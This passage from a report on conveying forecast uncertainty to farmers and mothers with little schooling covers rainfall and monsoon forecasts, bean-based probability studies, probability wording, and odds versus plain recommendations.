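The first forecast gives a farmer almost no information, while the third is a good reason to plant a crop that needs plenty of water. A farmer who hears only the last column can't tell them apart. This is the same flat retelling as in the pneumonia example, but here an agency writes it with the odds in front of it, so poor memory can't be the cause. A farmer who asks the extension agent how likely the forecast is may find that the agent never received the odds either.

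Farmers who do hear the odds often misread the categories. "Normal" here means only the middle third of past seasons, but it sounds like a judgement about what rain should be like. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which farmers on communal land in Zimbabwe called most years "below normal" and very few "normal", while Namibian farmers counted some unusually wet years as normal. Australian farmers confused the chance of an event with its direction, especially when a forecast gave a lower chance of above-median rain. Even professionals disagree about what the percentages mean, and Ethiopia's weather service has interpreted them as shares of the country's land area.

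Zimbabwe's forecast for the 1997–98 season is the best-known example of such a misreading. A strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to southern Africa, was under way, and the forecast gave higher than usual odds of below-normal rain. Many farmers took this to mean that there would be no rain. A farmer who considers most years "below normal" could just as easily have taken it to mean an ordinary season. Listeners had no figure to correct either reading.

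Zimbabwean farmers still get much of this information from other people. In *Access and Use of Seasonal Weather Forecasts for Maize Production in Zimbabwe*, Manzvera, Anaman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 502 maize farmers in Manicaland province. Of these, 92% had received a seasonal forecast for 2022–23. Radio reached 79%, while 30% heard from extension officers and 30% from other farmers in the village. Most who received a forecast acted on it, usually by changing their maize variety or planting date. These figures don't measure whether farmers understood the forecasts, so some may have changed their plans because of a forecast that barely differed from one-in-three odds.

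Manzvera and colleagues interviewed officials and other experts, who complained that forecasts were too technical and not available in local languages. Whoever translates "below normal" into Shona therefore has to decide what "normal" means, usually without knowing how the forecasters defined it. More than half of the farmers also used traditional signs, such as the flowering of certain trees, which they learned mostly from village elders. A farmer may therefore hear both an elder's prediction and a modern forecast with its odds removed, and have no way to compare their reliability.

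### Two days with a graph

Hansen and colleagues would rather teach farmers to read the whole forecast than simplify it. They use a graph that shows the chance of the season bringing more than any given amount of rain. A farmer whose maize needs 600 mm can look up the chance of getting more than that. A tercile forecast, which divides seasons into three groups by rainfall, gives her the odds only for the boundaries between the groups.

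The method assumes that farmers can handle basic numbers but not that they can read. It also assumes that they already understand uncertain weather through experience, and begins with what they remember:

1. The group agrees on local words for ideas such as "forecast" and "probability", which may have no exact equivalent.
2. Farmers recall whether each of the last five seasons was dry, medium or wet, then compare their memories with measured rainfall and plot it on a graph.
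3. They sort past seasons by rainfall and count how often it passed a given amount, for example 600 mm in 10 of 30 years. The facilitator then explains that this gives a chance of about 33% for next year.
4. They learn how a forecast shifts those chances, by looking at past El Niño years or imagining their farm in a wetter or drier place.
5. The facilitator presents the forecast for the coming season.
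6. Farmers discuss what, if anything, they will do differently.

The first four steps are training that farmers need only once. The pilot workshops took 12 to 14 hours over two days, and Hansen and colleagues recommend no more than about 30 farmers at a time. Here the intermediary shows farmers how to find the odds for themselves instead of retelling a conclusion, so they no longer depend on her remembering to mention the odds.

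The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited. At every pilot, groups of farmers interpreted made-up forecasts correctly and suggested sensible responses, including some that local experts hadn't considered. But one quick farmer could have supplied the answer for a whole group, and the groups did this during or just after the training.

The only quantitative evaluation covered 117 farmers in Kenya in 2011. Villages had either the training, a workshop that gave farming advice based on the forecast, both, or neither. Farmers with any kind of workshop planted a smaller area, farmed it more intensively and harvested more cereal than those with none. The training was more closely linked to how much farmers would pay for forecasts, while the advice was more closely linked to changes in farming and yields.

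That season's forecast leaned only slightly towards a wet season, so some of the gain may have come from two days of discussing farming with experts rather than from better knowledge of the odds. Hansen and colleagues warn that differences between the few villages could explain the results, and that they have not rigorously compared their method with other ways of presenting a forecast.

A programme in Rwanda that used the graphs and parts of the workshop reached more than 110,000 farmers. Extension staff and other trained facilitators printed the graphs for each location. At 30 farmers per workshop, reaching that many farmers would take nearly 3,700 workshops, and reaching 38 million would take more than 1.2 million.

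### Thirty-eight million text messages

India's Ministry of Agriculture chose a much cheaper method. In May and June 2025, it texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive in their area. The forecasts came from AI models that predict the atmosphere and don't write advice. According to the University of Chicago, whose researchers led the work, the forecasts combined Google's NeuralGCM and a European model with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that farmers differ in their options and in what they risk, which is one reason to give them probabilities.

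The year was a good test of the new forecasts because the monsoon reached southern India early, stopped for nearly three weeks and then moved north again. Farmers farther north often wait for news from the south, so many would have expected early rain. The new forecasts predicted the pause.

Precision Development (PxD), a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone, led the design of the messages and tested different versions with farmers. PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) states that farmers preferred words such as "high chance" together with a number, and that they understood the number better with a ratio added, as in "20%, meaning 20 in 100". They also liked short messages in familiar language, such as "continuous rainy season". These preferences conflict, because adding a percentage and a ratio makes a message longer. PxD doesn't report how many farmers understood each version.

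One farmer's account gives some idea of what people remember. Arvindkumar Haridas recalled a forecast of "continuous rainfall before 24th June in your area, with high chances." He kept the date and the word for the odds, but if the message also had a percentage, he didn't repeat it. His account comes from an annual report, and such reports tend to feature satisfied farmers, so he may remember more than most. Still, he kept more of the uncertainty than many people did when retelling economic forecasts.

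Another farmer, Parasnath Tiwari, said that the forecast had been accurate and that he would rely on scientists in future. One accurate forecast is weak evidence that a probabilistic forecast is reliable. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, describes an earlier forecast to villagers in the state of Telangana that the monsoon was "likely" to start between two dates in June. Tests on fifty years of past data suggest that this kind of forecast is right about 73% of the time. When it is wrong, roughly one year in four, a farmer who remembers the dates but not the word "likely" may conclude that the scientists failed.

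After the 2025 forecasts, government call centres surveyed farmers in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that between 31% and 52% had changed their planting decisions, mostly when they prepared land and sowed. These figures are self-reported, and without a comparison group they don't show how many farmers would have made the same changes anyway. They also don't show that farmers understood the odds, since a farmer can change a sowing date without understanding them.

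PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomized comparison in the state of Odisha. The state government phoned farmers in 57 randomly chosen blocks, or local districts, with a recorded forecast. These farmers also received the national text messages, while farmers in about 60 other blocks received only the texts. Interviewers then phoned 1,007 farmers from the first group and 1,051 from the second to ask whether they remembered the forecast, understood it and used it.

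*Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) lists "probability comprehension" and sharing the message with others among its outcomes. These are the two most useful measurements for understanding how forecasts are relayed. The registration was written before the study ended and gives no results. If farmers who also heard the forecast understand the odds better, it will probably be because many can't easily read the texts or because hearing a message twice helps. The design can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether an extension agent would have explained the forecast better or worse than a recording, because neither group had an agent.

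### What skipping the intermediary gains and loses

The clearest gain is lower cost. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) puts the cost of sending the Indian forecasts at less than half a US cent per farmer, or under $190,000 for all 38 million. The ministry also controlled the wording, so each farmer received the hedge that the designers had tested, and nobody in between could soften it, forget it or turn it into "normal to above-normal". A programme can test a text message on a few hundred people and then send everyone else exactly the same words, which it can't do with a conversation.

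Farmers can also use odds sent to them directly. PxD's *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers* reports that farmers who received the chance of an inch or more of rain, along with a typical amount, trusted the forecasts more than those who received only a single amount. Their expectations were also closer to the forecast.

But a farmer who can't read a text message will probably ask a child or neighbour to read it aloud, so the message again passes through an intermediary, who has no training and perhaps no interest in farming. Sambasivan called this proximate translation. The farmer may still hear the hedge if the helper reads out every word, but a helper who glances at the screen and says "rain by the 24th" leaves it out.

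The ministry found recipients through public registers, including one for a scheme that pays landholding farmers. Tenants and labourers who own no land were therefore less likely to get a message, though they too have to decide when to plant or look for work. Those who got none had to rely on people like Tiwari, who told the University of Chicago that he had shared the forecast with other farmers. The Innovation Commission counts such sharing as a benefit of forecasts, and it may well be one, since even a rough idea of when the rain will come is better than none. But it also means that, by skipping extension agents, the ministry turned many of the 38 million recipients into intermediaries. If they retold forecasts as the American participants did, their neighbours heard the date but few of the odds.

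Forecasts also go out of date. The Indian programme sent weekly updates, according to PxD's *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*. A recipient can see that the odds have changed since last week, but a neighbour who heard only about the first message may never learn of the change. When the monsoon stalled, a farmer who had heard only the early news from the south might have sown too soon.

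Recorded calls partly solve the reading problem. In a pilot in northern Nigeria, PxD sends one or two calls a week in Hausa to about 10,000 farmers, who can phone a hotline to hear the advice again. Farmers answered 74% of the calls, and the average "listening rate" was 84%. If the listening rate is the share of each message that people heard before hanging up, they are most likely to miss the end. Writers often put caveats there, so it may be better to move them near the beginning.

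In 2026, the Indian state of Telangana began offering monsoon forecasts over WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images. According to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*, the aim is to reach farmers across literacy levels. Indian government institutes developed the forecasting model, and a research group that worked on the 2025 programme will evaluate the service. WhatsApp requires a smartphone and mobile data, which excludes some of the poorest farmers. However, a farmer who can't read can both understand a voice note and forward it, which she can't do with a call or a text. Her neighbour then hears the original words, including "high chance", instead of what she remembers of them.

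Farmers can't ask a recording or a text about their own fields. An extension agent can tell them that a low-lying plot will flood if the rain comes early, or that a farmer with only enough seed for one sowing should wait. India has a telephone hotline for farmers, but a farmer has to know what to ask. In Hansen and colleagues' workshops, by contrast, the facilitator could see who had misunderstood the graph and go back a step.

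### A chatbot for the agent

A chatbot could give extension agents some of what both approaches lack. Farmer.Chat, from the nonprofit Digital Green, serves extension agents as well as farmers, so an agent can be in the same position as an ASHA with a health chatbot. PxD has piloted PaddyAI, which helps its own staff prepare personalised voice messages for farmers. The intermediary is then an office worker, who can check the wording before a recording goes out but can also delete a hedge from thousands of messages at once. India's BharatVistaar, which the agriculture ministry launched in February 2026, gives AI advice directly to farmers.

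PxD reports on these tools as projects under development and does not measure what farmers learn from them. The Malawian scores suggest that a chatbot might help most by filling gaps in the agents' own knowledge. Agents were missing more than a quarter of the details before they taught anyone, and an agent who can look up the spacing in a field doesn't need to have remembered it from a training course. Lead farmers lost less, and a chatbot on the agent's phone wouldn't reduce that loss unless the agent sent them the answer or left them a checklist.

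How the chatbot handles disagreement in its sources also matters. Niu and Ragasa's 2017 paper contains two different recommendations for the depth of a pit. A chatbot answering from it could state one confidently, or it could report the conflict to the agent and suggest digging a few pits at each depth to compare the harvests. The agent could pass on that suggestion without mentioning uncertainty, and a lead farmer who followed it would still learn which depth worked on her own land.

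## What forms of uncertainty can people with little schooling use?

Many people who never went to school can judge chances well and express them by putting beans on a plate. Words such as "low likelihood" are less dependable because people use the same phrase for very different chances. In most research with beans, however, people report their own beliefs, whereas a mother who hears a model's odds from a health worker has to understand someone else's estimate. Only a few studies come close to testing that kind of understanding.

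### Ten beans on a plate

In *Measuring subjective expectations in developing countries*, Delavande, Giné and McKenzie (2011) reviewed surveys that asked for probabilities. They found that people in developing countries can generally answer such questions, and that the answers help predict later behaviour and economic decisions. They rejected the fear that people who can't read would not understand the question, which is part of why survey researchers have often avoided asking poor people for probabilities.

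Delavande and Kohler (2009), in *Subjective expectations in the context of HIV/AIDS in Malawi*, describe the procedure in full. Of the 3,172 rural adults in their analysis, a fifth had no schooling and 65% had only primary schooling. An interviewer gave each person a cup of ten beans and asked them to put some on a plate to show how likely an event was. No beans meant the event was certain not to happen, five meant it was as likely as not, and ten meant it was certain to happen. The interviewer explained this with Bawo, a local board game, in which putting down seven beans for a win meant expecting to win about seven games in ten over a long run.

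To check understanding, the interviewer asked how likely the person was to go to the market within two days, and then within two weeks. Anyone who goes within two days has also gone within two weeks, so the second answer should never be lower than the first. Only 19 of 3,221 people (0.6%) broke this rule. Even if all 19 had no schooling, they would make up only about 3% of the unschooled group. But the interviewers left the beans from the first answer on the plate as a reminder, and had instructions to correct anyone who broke the rule and invite a new answer, so more people may have made the mistake at first.

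Other surveys suggest that they did. *Touching beliefs* (Maffioli and Mohanan, 2018) surveyed 300 adults in rural Uttar Pradesh, a third of them without schooling, and did not remind them of their first answer. About 9% broke the rule. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* (Delavande, Lee and Menon, 2017) asked the same question of Indians aged 45 and over, nearly half of whom had never been to school, and 21% broke the rule at first. The published figures imply that roughly 25% of the unschooled people and 18% of the others did so, so schooling made only a modest difference. In a comparable American survey, about 23% of older people gave inconsistent answers about their chances of survival.

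People had much more trouble making the chances of an event and its opposite add up. When Delavande and colleagues asked how likely people were to win a game of Ludo, and then how likely they were to lose it, only 35% gave answers that added up to the required ten beans, or 52% allowing for one bean of rounding. A mother who hears that her daughter has "7 chances in 10" of having pneumonia may therefore not work out that there are 3 chances in 10 of something else, so the health worker would do better to tell her both.

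The answers were also informative. In Malawi, people who had gone to the market more than ten times in the previous month put down about 2.4 more beans for going within two weeks than people who had gone twice or less. People with little land expected food shortages more than those with a lot. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024) found that Malawians who gave themselves lower chances of survival in 2010 were less likely to be alive in 2017.

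But people often got the overall size of a risk wrong. When Delavande and Kohler asked how likely a local newborn was to die within a year, the answers averaged 25%, while a national survey put the rural rate at about 10%. Delavande and Kohler call these beliefs fairly accurate because one bean was the most common answer, but nearly 18% of people chose five. Malawians over 45 also underestimated their own chance of living another five years, putting it at 46% to 58%, depending on the survey year, when the true figure was 83% to 87%. People were therefore better at telling higher risks from lower ones than at estimating their size. They could probably use a model's odds, but many would start from a belief that was far off.

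### Judging chances without numbers

People can also compare chances without stating any number. Fontanari, Gonzalez and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic cognition in two indigenous Mayan groups*, tested adults in remote parts of Guatemala who could not read and had no formal knowledge of numbers. In one task (described in Medical Xpress' *Humans could have an innate sense of probability, research shows*, 2014), the experimenter showed them eight chips, four round and four square, with five in one colour and three in another. They bet on the colour of the next chip. The experimenter then drew a chip, revealed only its shape, and had them bet on its colour. The adults did as well as Mayan schoolchildren aged 7 to 9 and Italian adults.

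*Basic understanding of posterior probability* explains that a person can see that there are more ways to draw a red chip than a green one without counting either. Someone without number words could therefore bet correctly on red, but could not say that red has 5 chances in 8. A spoken "5 in 8" might mean nothing to her, even though she would see at once from the chips that red is more likely.

The instructions also matter. Alonso-Díaz, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2019), in *Intrinsic whole number bias in an indigenous population*, tested the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian rain forest and had about four years of schooling on average. Each person saw two pictures of red and black dots, one half red and the other three-quarters red, and was asked to pick the one with the better chance of a red dot. The first group of 86 people heard only spoken instructions in their own language,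 and it was hard to tell whether they were comparing shares or just numbers of dots. The researchers then added practice with feedback, mostly using pairs in which one picture was entirely red. After this, 76 people chose correctly 98% of the time when both pictures had equally many red dots, and 94% when the better picture had fewer.

This suggests that a worker explaining odds should show an easy example before the real one. If all ten beans are dark, drawing a dark one is certain. The worker can then swap three for white ones so the mother can see what changes.

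A project in Zimbabwe used a task closer to a real decision. According to the publisher Tudor Rose, Anthony Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata had almost 100 subsistence farmers bet on a roulette wheel that was half red and half green. A winning bet on red paid 2 Zimbabwe dollars and one on green paid 3, so green was always the better bet. At first, almost everyone placed some bets on red.

The farmers then played ten rounds with a wheel divided into "good rains" and "drought". Planting maize paid 5 dollars in good rains and nothing in a drought, while millet paid 3 and 2. If p is the chance of good rains, the average payments are:

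maize = 5p

millet = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Maize is therefore the better choice only when p is above one-half. The farmers changed their bets as the researchers changed the size of each part of the wheel. When they returned to the red and green wheel, almost half put every bet on green, including close to 60% of the women but just over 30% of the men. These farmers were using odds that someone else had set, as a mother would. But they could see the odds and learn from quick results, whereas a farmer who plants on a forecast waits months for the result.

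### What does "low likelihood" mean?

Probability words are the easiest form of uncertainty for an intermediary to pass on, since they need no paper, screen or arithmetic. The trouble is that listeners can't tell how likely the speaker means. Delavande and Kohler asked people in Malawi how likely they were to have HIV, once with words and once with beans. These are the percentages of people using each phrase who put down each number of beans:

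| Beans | "No likelihood" | "Low likelihood" | "Medium likelihood" | "High likelihood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| 1–2 | 9 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 28 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | under 1 | 7 | 71 | 7 |
| 6–7 | under 1 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| 8–10 | under 1 | under 1 | 1 | 70 |

The average chance rose with each phrase, from 4% to 22%, 44% and 79%. But people who said "low likelihood" put down anywhere from no beans to five. Some of this spread reflects real differences in what people believed about their own chances, and some reflects how they used the phrase. Either way, a listener can't tell whether "low" means 1 chance in 10 or 4 in 10. About a tenth of those who said "no likelihood" put down at least one bean, so a health worker who says there is no chance of a side effect may mean only that the chance is small.

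Educated people have trouble with these words too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability phrases numerical meanings. "Likely" means a chance of more than 66%, and "unlikely" less than 33%. In 2014, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on a survey that asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what the phrases meant to them. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% interpreted them as the panel intended. People tended to underestimate the high probabilities and overestimate the low ones.

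Retelling caused a similar pull towards the middle in the forecast experiments, and the two effects could add up. A worker might weaken the model's "very likely" to "likely", and the mother might then take "likely" to mean barely more than an even chance.

The survey covered 17 languages, and the pull towards the middle appeared in all of them. Adding numbers to the phrases raised the share of correct interpretations to 40% and made interpretations more alike across languages. This is a good reason to keep a number next to a hedge that software or a worker will translate, since "7 in 10" is harder to mistranslate than "likely". But even with the numbers, most interpretations were wrong, and a survey about wording from a scientific report can't show how people who don't read would interpret the phrases.

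Some words also affect what people think of the source. Youboox's *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in the United Kingdom. Certain IPCC phrases made respondents think that scientists were divided, or that a prediction was extreme or implausible. A mother who hears a hedge about her sick child could likewise think that the worker and the clinic disagree.

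### Percentages or "7 in 10"?

Advice on how to present numbers to patients is often firmer than the evidence supports. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), a systematic review, recommends pairing any probability word with a number range, written as "X in 100" and never as a percentage or "1 in X". *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a larger review of 218 findings from 99 articles, rates most of the evidence as weak or insufficient.

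The studies in that review had mixed results on whether people find or remember percentages better than frequencies. One strong study found that people picked out percentages more accurately than rates such as "12 in 1,000". Of three weaker studies, one found no difference, one slightly favoured rates and one favoured percentages.

Other findings are more useful for an intermediary who has to remember a figure. People recalled whole numbers best, and recall worsened with each extra decimal place. Two weeks after using a heart-risk calculator, people remembered their "heart age" and its difference from their real age better than they remembered percentages. A 50-year-old with a heart age of 60 can compare that number with their own age, but has nothing familiar to compare "12%" with.

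Rates are also easier to calculate with when they share a denominator, the second number in the ratio. In the "1 in X" format, the denominator changes with each rate, so a listener who notices only the last number could think that "1 in 20" is a bigger risk than "1 in 5".

All of this evidence concerns readers. Ancker and colleagues define each task as something a reader does with written or graphical material. Someone in a rich country with low numeracy can usually read "7%" but may misjudge what it means, and a better layout may help her. A mother who can't read may be good at comparing chances, but she depends on what someone says or shows her. Findings about layout and decimal places therefore apply more directly to the worker who reads the model's answer than to the mother.

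For the mother, "7 in 10" is more practical than "70%" because a worker can show it with beans or fingers. It also avoids the percent sign, which one Indian health worker ignored when she mistook a confidence figure for a temperature. None of these studies tested fingers, but a worker always has them with her. A scale of ten also seems precise enough for most purposes. When Ciancio and colleagues let Malawians split a peanut to show a half-step, fewer than 3% did. *Eliciting probabilistic expectations with visual aids in developing countries* reports an experiment in India in which people gave similar answers with different numbers of beans, although more beans added some precision.

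Beans do not work well for rare events. If a side effect affects 1 woman in 1,000, the nearest number of beans is zero, but in the Malawian script an empty plate means that the event will not happen. A worker would need a different comparison, such as one woman in several villages, and would have to remember it correctly.

A number that is easy to say can still disappear, as most of the confidence figures did in the forecast experiments.

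### Pictures and objects

An icon array shows a probability as a group of small symbols, some of them coloured. For 7 in 10, it would have seven coloured symbols and three uncoloured ones. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people remember the numbers better when the symbols look like people than when they are blocks.

Ciancio and colleagues used a similar picture in a trial with 1,481 Malawians aged 45 and over, who averaged 3.5 years of schooling. In half the villages, participants watched three videos in which actors explained why Malawians now live longer. They then saw a sheet showing how many of ten people of their own age and sex would be alive, and how many would be dead, in five and ten years. The sheet gave both numbers to avoid pushing people towards one or the other.

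A year later, people in these villages put a healthy person's chance of surviving five years about 6% higher than people in the other villages did. They also took fewer sexual risks. An estimated 6.4% had had several sexual partners and not used a condom the last time they had sex, compared with 7.6% elsewhere, and 36.1% had abstained from sex for a year, compared with 33.3%. The researchers think this was because people realised that partners with HIV were also living longer, which made casual sex riskier.

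The picture of ten people may not have caused any of this. If people had learned from the numbers, those whose beliefs were furthest from the truth should have changed them most, and they did not. Ciancio and colleagues therefore suspect that the story in the videos had more influence. That is encouraging for messages passed on by workers, because a worker can retell a story from memory, but a story that people are living longer conveys only the direction of the change.

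The new information also raised people's estimates of other people's survival, but their expectations of their own survival stayed about the same. A mother could likewise accept that seven in ten children with these symptoms have pneumonia and still believe that her daughter doesn't have it.

A worker can't easily remember an icon array, but she can make one from beans, stones or marks in the dust. If she uses ten beans to show a seven-in-ten chance, she should leave all ten in view. Ancker, Benda and colleagues report in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that showing only the affected people in an array changes how likely the event seems. Putting seven beans on a plate and keeping the other three in a bag would have the same effect. She also needs to explain what the beans stand for. The health workers who tried the jaundice app mistook pictures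 explaining its prediction for pictures of symptoms, and a mother could similarly think seven dark beans mean seven sick children in the village.

Maffioli and Mohanan compared 20 beans with a touchscreen slider on which one picture grew as the other shrank. At 75%, the picture for the event was three times the size of the other. People gave similar answers with both methods but found the slider easier (they rated its difficulty at 2.3 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for beans). The slider also shows both sides of the odds, which might help the many people whose Ludo answers did not add up. But people used it to give their own estimates, not to learn a probability from someone else, and a worker without a charged phone can't use it. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024) reviewed interactive and animated graphics for communicating probability and found insufficient evidence for them.

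### Common misreadings of chance

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a forecast even when they receive the correct odds. The forecast for Zimbabwe's 1997–98 season gave a 50% chance of below-normal rain in the main months and, according to Tudor Rose, a 35% chance of near-normal rain and a 15% chance of above-normal rain. Near-normal or better rain was therefore as likely as below-normal rain, but many farmers understood the forecast as "no rains". Newspapers and broadcasters warned of catastrophic crop failures, and many farmers planted only a small part of their land.

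"Five in ten" can be misunderstood because people also use it to mean that they don't know. In Malawi, 46% of answers to the question about winning at Bawo were zero, five or ten beans. The share was almost the same in American surveys about future income and catching the flu, so schooling doesn't remove this habit. If a model gives a child a 50% chance of pneumonia because half of similar children have it, the mother may take this to mean that nobody has any idea.

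A bigger number can also make the same chance seem better. When two pictures had equal odds, the Tsimane' who got every comparison right chose the one with more red dots 72% of the time. American adults did much the same. A worker who tells one mother "7 in 10" and another "70 in 100" may therefore give them slightly different impressions.

Farmers face a further temptation when they think about several seasons at once. Suppose that a drought comes one year in three, and that the last two years were good. It is easy to feel that a drought is now due. If each season is independent of the one before, the chance is still one in three. The feeling probably comes from mixing up two questions. Before the three years began, the chance of at least one drought was

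1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%.

After two good years, the chance of drought in the third is unchanged. Seasons are not perfectly independent, and an El Niño can make drought more likely, but two good harvests alone do not. None of these studies measured how many farmers mistakenly believe that a drought is due after good years. Some of the Zimbabweans who kept betting on red may have thought that red was due, although they could also have been hedging.

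People can make a related mistake by judging a forecast on a single result, as a farmer might after the monsoon misses its predicted dates. A mother could see how often the less likely result comes up by repeatedly drawing beans from a bag of seven dark and three white ones. This takes a few minutes that a busy worker may not have, and nobody in these studies tried it with medical advice.

### Asking the listener to repeat it

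Teach-back can catch such misunderstandings. The health worker asks the listener to explain the message in her own words, corrects anything missing or wrong, and asks again. This replaces the question "Do you understand?", which people tend to answer with yes. In Ciancio and colleagues' trial, 98% of people said they had understood the information, but their later beliefs showed little sign that they had used the exact figures.

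None of these studies tested teach-back with a probability supplied by someone else. The nearest evidence comes from the survey of older Indians. When people gave a lower chance of going to the market within two weeks than within two days, the interviewer explained the mistake in a few sentences and asked again. The number who made this mistake fell from about 94 of 447 to 20. This is a large improvement after such a brief explanation, but the interviewer had told them which answer needed more beans, so some may have complied without understanding. A stricter test would have used a new question, preferably a few days later.

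For the feverish girl, a worker could ask, "Out of ten children like her, how many have pneumonia?" and then, "What about the others?" The second question matters because many people in India gave chances of winning and losing that didn't add up to the total. She could also ask, "What will you do if she stops drinking?", which checks the most important caveat without numbers. Such questions might help the worker too, since people who retold economic forecasts could usually recall how reliable a forecast was when asked. But the worker can correct the mother only from what she herself remembers. If she has already forgotten that the model was unsure, the mother will accurately repeat what she was told, that her daughter has pneumonia, and neither of them will notice the omission.

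## Should the end user hear the odds or only a recommendation?

A mother may not need to hear that a risk is 7 in 10, even if she understands it. If the medicine is safe and cheap, she would probably give it at 5 in 10 or 9 in 10 too. Odds matter most when people facing the same risk should act differently because their circumstances differ, as farmers often should. In other cases, a worker can recommend an action, or say what to watch for and what to do if it happens. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, most of the mothers could not read, but almost all caregivers reported this second kind of advice correctly about a week later.

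### Two farmers and one forecast

In work on India's 2025 monsoon forecasts, Aitken and colleagues argue for passing on probabilities because the forecasters could not know each farmer's land, savings or willingness to take risks. They rely on a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that removing information from a message will not, on average, improve the results of anyone who understands both versions. A farmer who knows the chance of rain can turn it into a yes or no, but she can't work out the chance if she hears only "yes".

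Their example is a false onset, a few days of rain that look like the start of the monsoon but give way to a dry spell that can kill young plants. If the chance of this is 30%, a farmer whose family lives off the crop may find planting too risky, while one with a secure income from elsewhere may plant.

Some invented payoffs show why. Planting now earns 100 if the rains last and nothing if they stop. Waiting earns 64 either way, because a late crop yields less. Planting now earns 70 on average, so a farmer who cared only about average income would plant. But most people also care about the risk of ending up with nothing. Economists represent this by making each extra unit of income worth less than the one before. Aitken and colleagues do so in another example by taking the square root of income, which gives:

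No other income: planting = 0.7 × √100 + 0.3 × √0 = 7; waiting = √64 = 8

Outside income of 100: planting = 0.7 × √200 + 0.3 × √100 ≈ 12.90; waiting = √164 ≈ 12.81

The farmer with no other income should wait once the risk passes 20%, and the farmer with outside income should wait once it passes about 32%. At a 10% risk both should plant, and at 50% both should wait, so a recommendation without the odds would serve them equally well. Between 20% and 32%, the first farmer should wait and the second should plant, so any single recommendation is wrong for one of them.

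The farmer with no other income loses more from the wrong message than the other farmer does. To her, planting now is worth the same as a certain 49, so a message that persuades her to plant leaves her 15 worse off. The other farmer loses only about 2.4 by waiting. A ministry that can send only one message at 30% should therefore say "wait".

### What the theorem takes for granted

The argument for giving end users probabilities assumes the probabilities are well calibrated. Aitken and colleagues found that the raw forecasts from one of their AI weather models were overconfident, and corrected this by combining the model with other information. A language model's "7 in 10" needs the same kind of check before anyone relies on it.

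Some farmers replace their own beliefs with the forecast. They are sure to benefit only if the forecast already includes what they know. In one part of India, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after June 26. But by then a farmer can see that it has not yet come, and including this in the calculation raises the chance to 42%. If she replaced her own view with the 9%, she would be worse informed than before. A mother may likewise know something that nobody told the chatbot, such as that her daughter drank normally all morning.

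Listeners must also understand the message. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on wording and context, and recommend careful testing. But in their model the forecaster sends the message directly to the farmer. An extension agent who reads about a 30% risk of false onset might tell farmers only that "the rains have come". The farmers then get a yes-or-no message with a cut-off that nobody has thought about. Blackwell's theorem no longer settles which policy is better, because a recommendation to wait that reaches farmers intact is not a less detailed version of odds that the agent has reduced to "the rains have come".

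To see how much delivery matters under the invented payoffs, suppose that half the farmers have outside income and that anyone who doesn't hear the number plants. If the ministry sends the odds, each farmer with no other income loses 15 when the number is left out. If it sends "wait", each farmer with outside income loses about 2.4. Sending the odds is better only if the number reaches at least 84% of the farmers, and most people who retold economic forecasts left such figures out. Other payoffs would give a different threshold, and some agents who dropped the number would say "wait", but a programme still can't assume that sending the odds will help farmers who don't hear them.

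### The case for a plain recommendation

Health protocols deal with uncertainty before the worker reaches the house. *Quality of Sick Child-Care Delivered by Community Health Workers in Tanzania* (Baynes, Mboya and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule for children with a recent cough. The worker counts the child's breaths and gives an antibiotic if there are fifty or more a minute in a baby under one, or forty or more in an older child. This rule treats some children who don't have pneumonia and misses some who do. The people who set the cut-offs had to weigh missed cases against unnecessary antibiotics, so the worker and the mother don't have to.

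Workers can follow such rules fairly well. Baynes and colleagues watched 60 of them treat about five children each, and had an expert re-examine every child. The workers gave the right treatment to 78% of the children, including 74% of those with pneumonia. They had nine months of training, far more than an ASHA gets. Even so, they checked properly for physical danger signs, such as a chest that draws inward, in only 39% of cases, which makes rules that depend on those checks much less useful.

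Many actions also suit nearly everyone. Oral rehydration salts for a child with diarrhoea are cheap and safe, so few families would refuse them at any plausible odds. A recommendation should also be easier to pass on accurately than the odds, because people in the forecast experiments retold claims much more reliably than the confidence attached to them.

A recommendation without the odds is most dangerous when the patient turns out to be an exception. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, a review, describes two studies of people whose doctors diagnosed their cancer late. In one, family doctors had often given a harmless explanation without discussing what else it could be. The researchers chose patients with late diagnoses, so the studies can't show how often false reassurance causes a delay. But a patient who has heard only the harmless explanation has less reason to come back.

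### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

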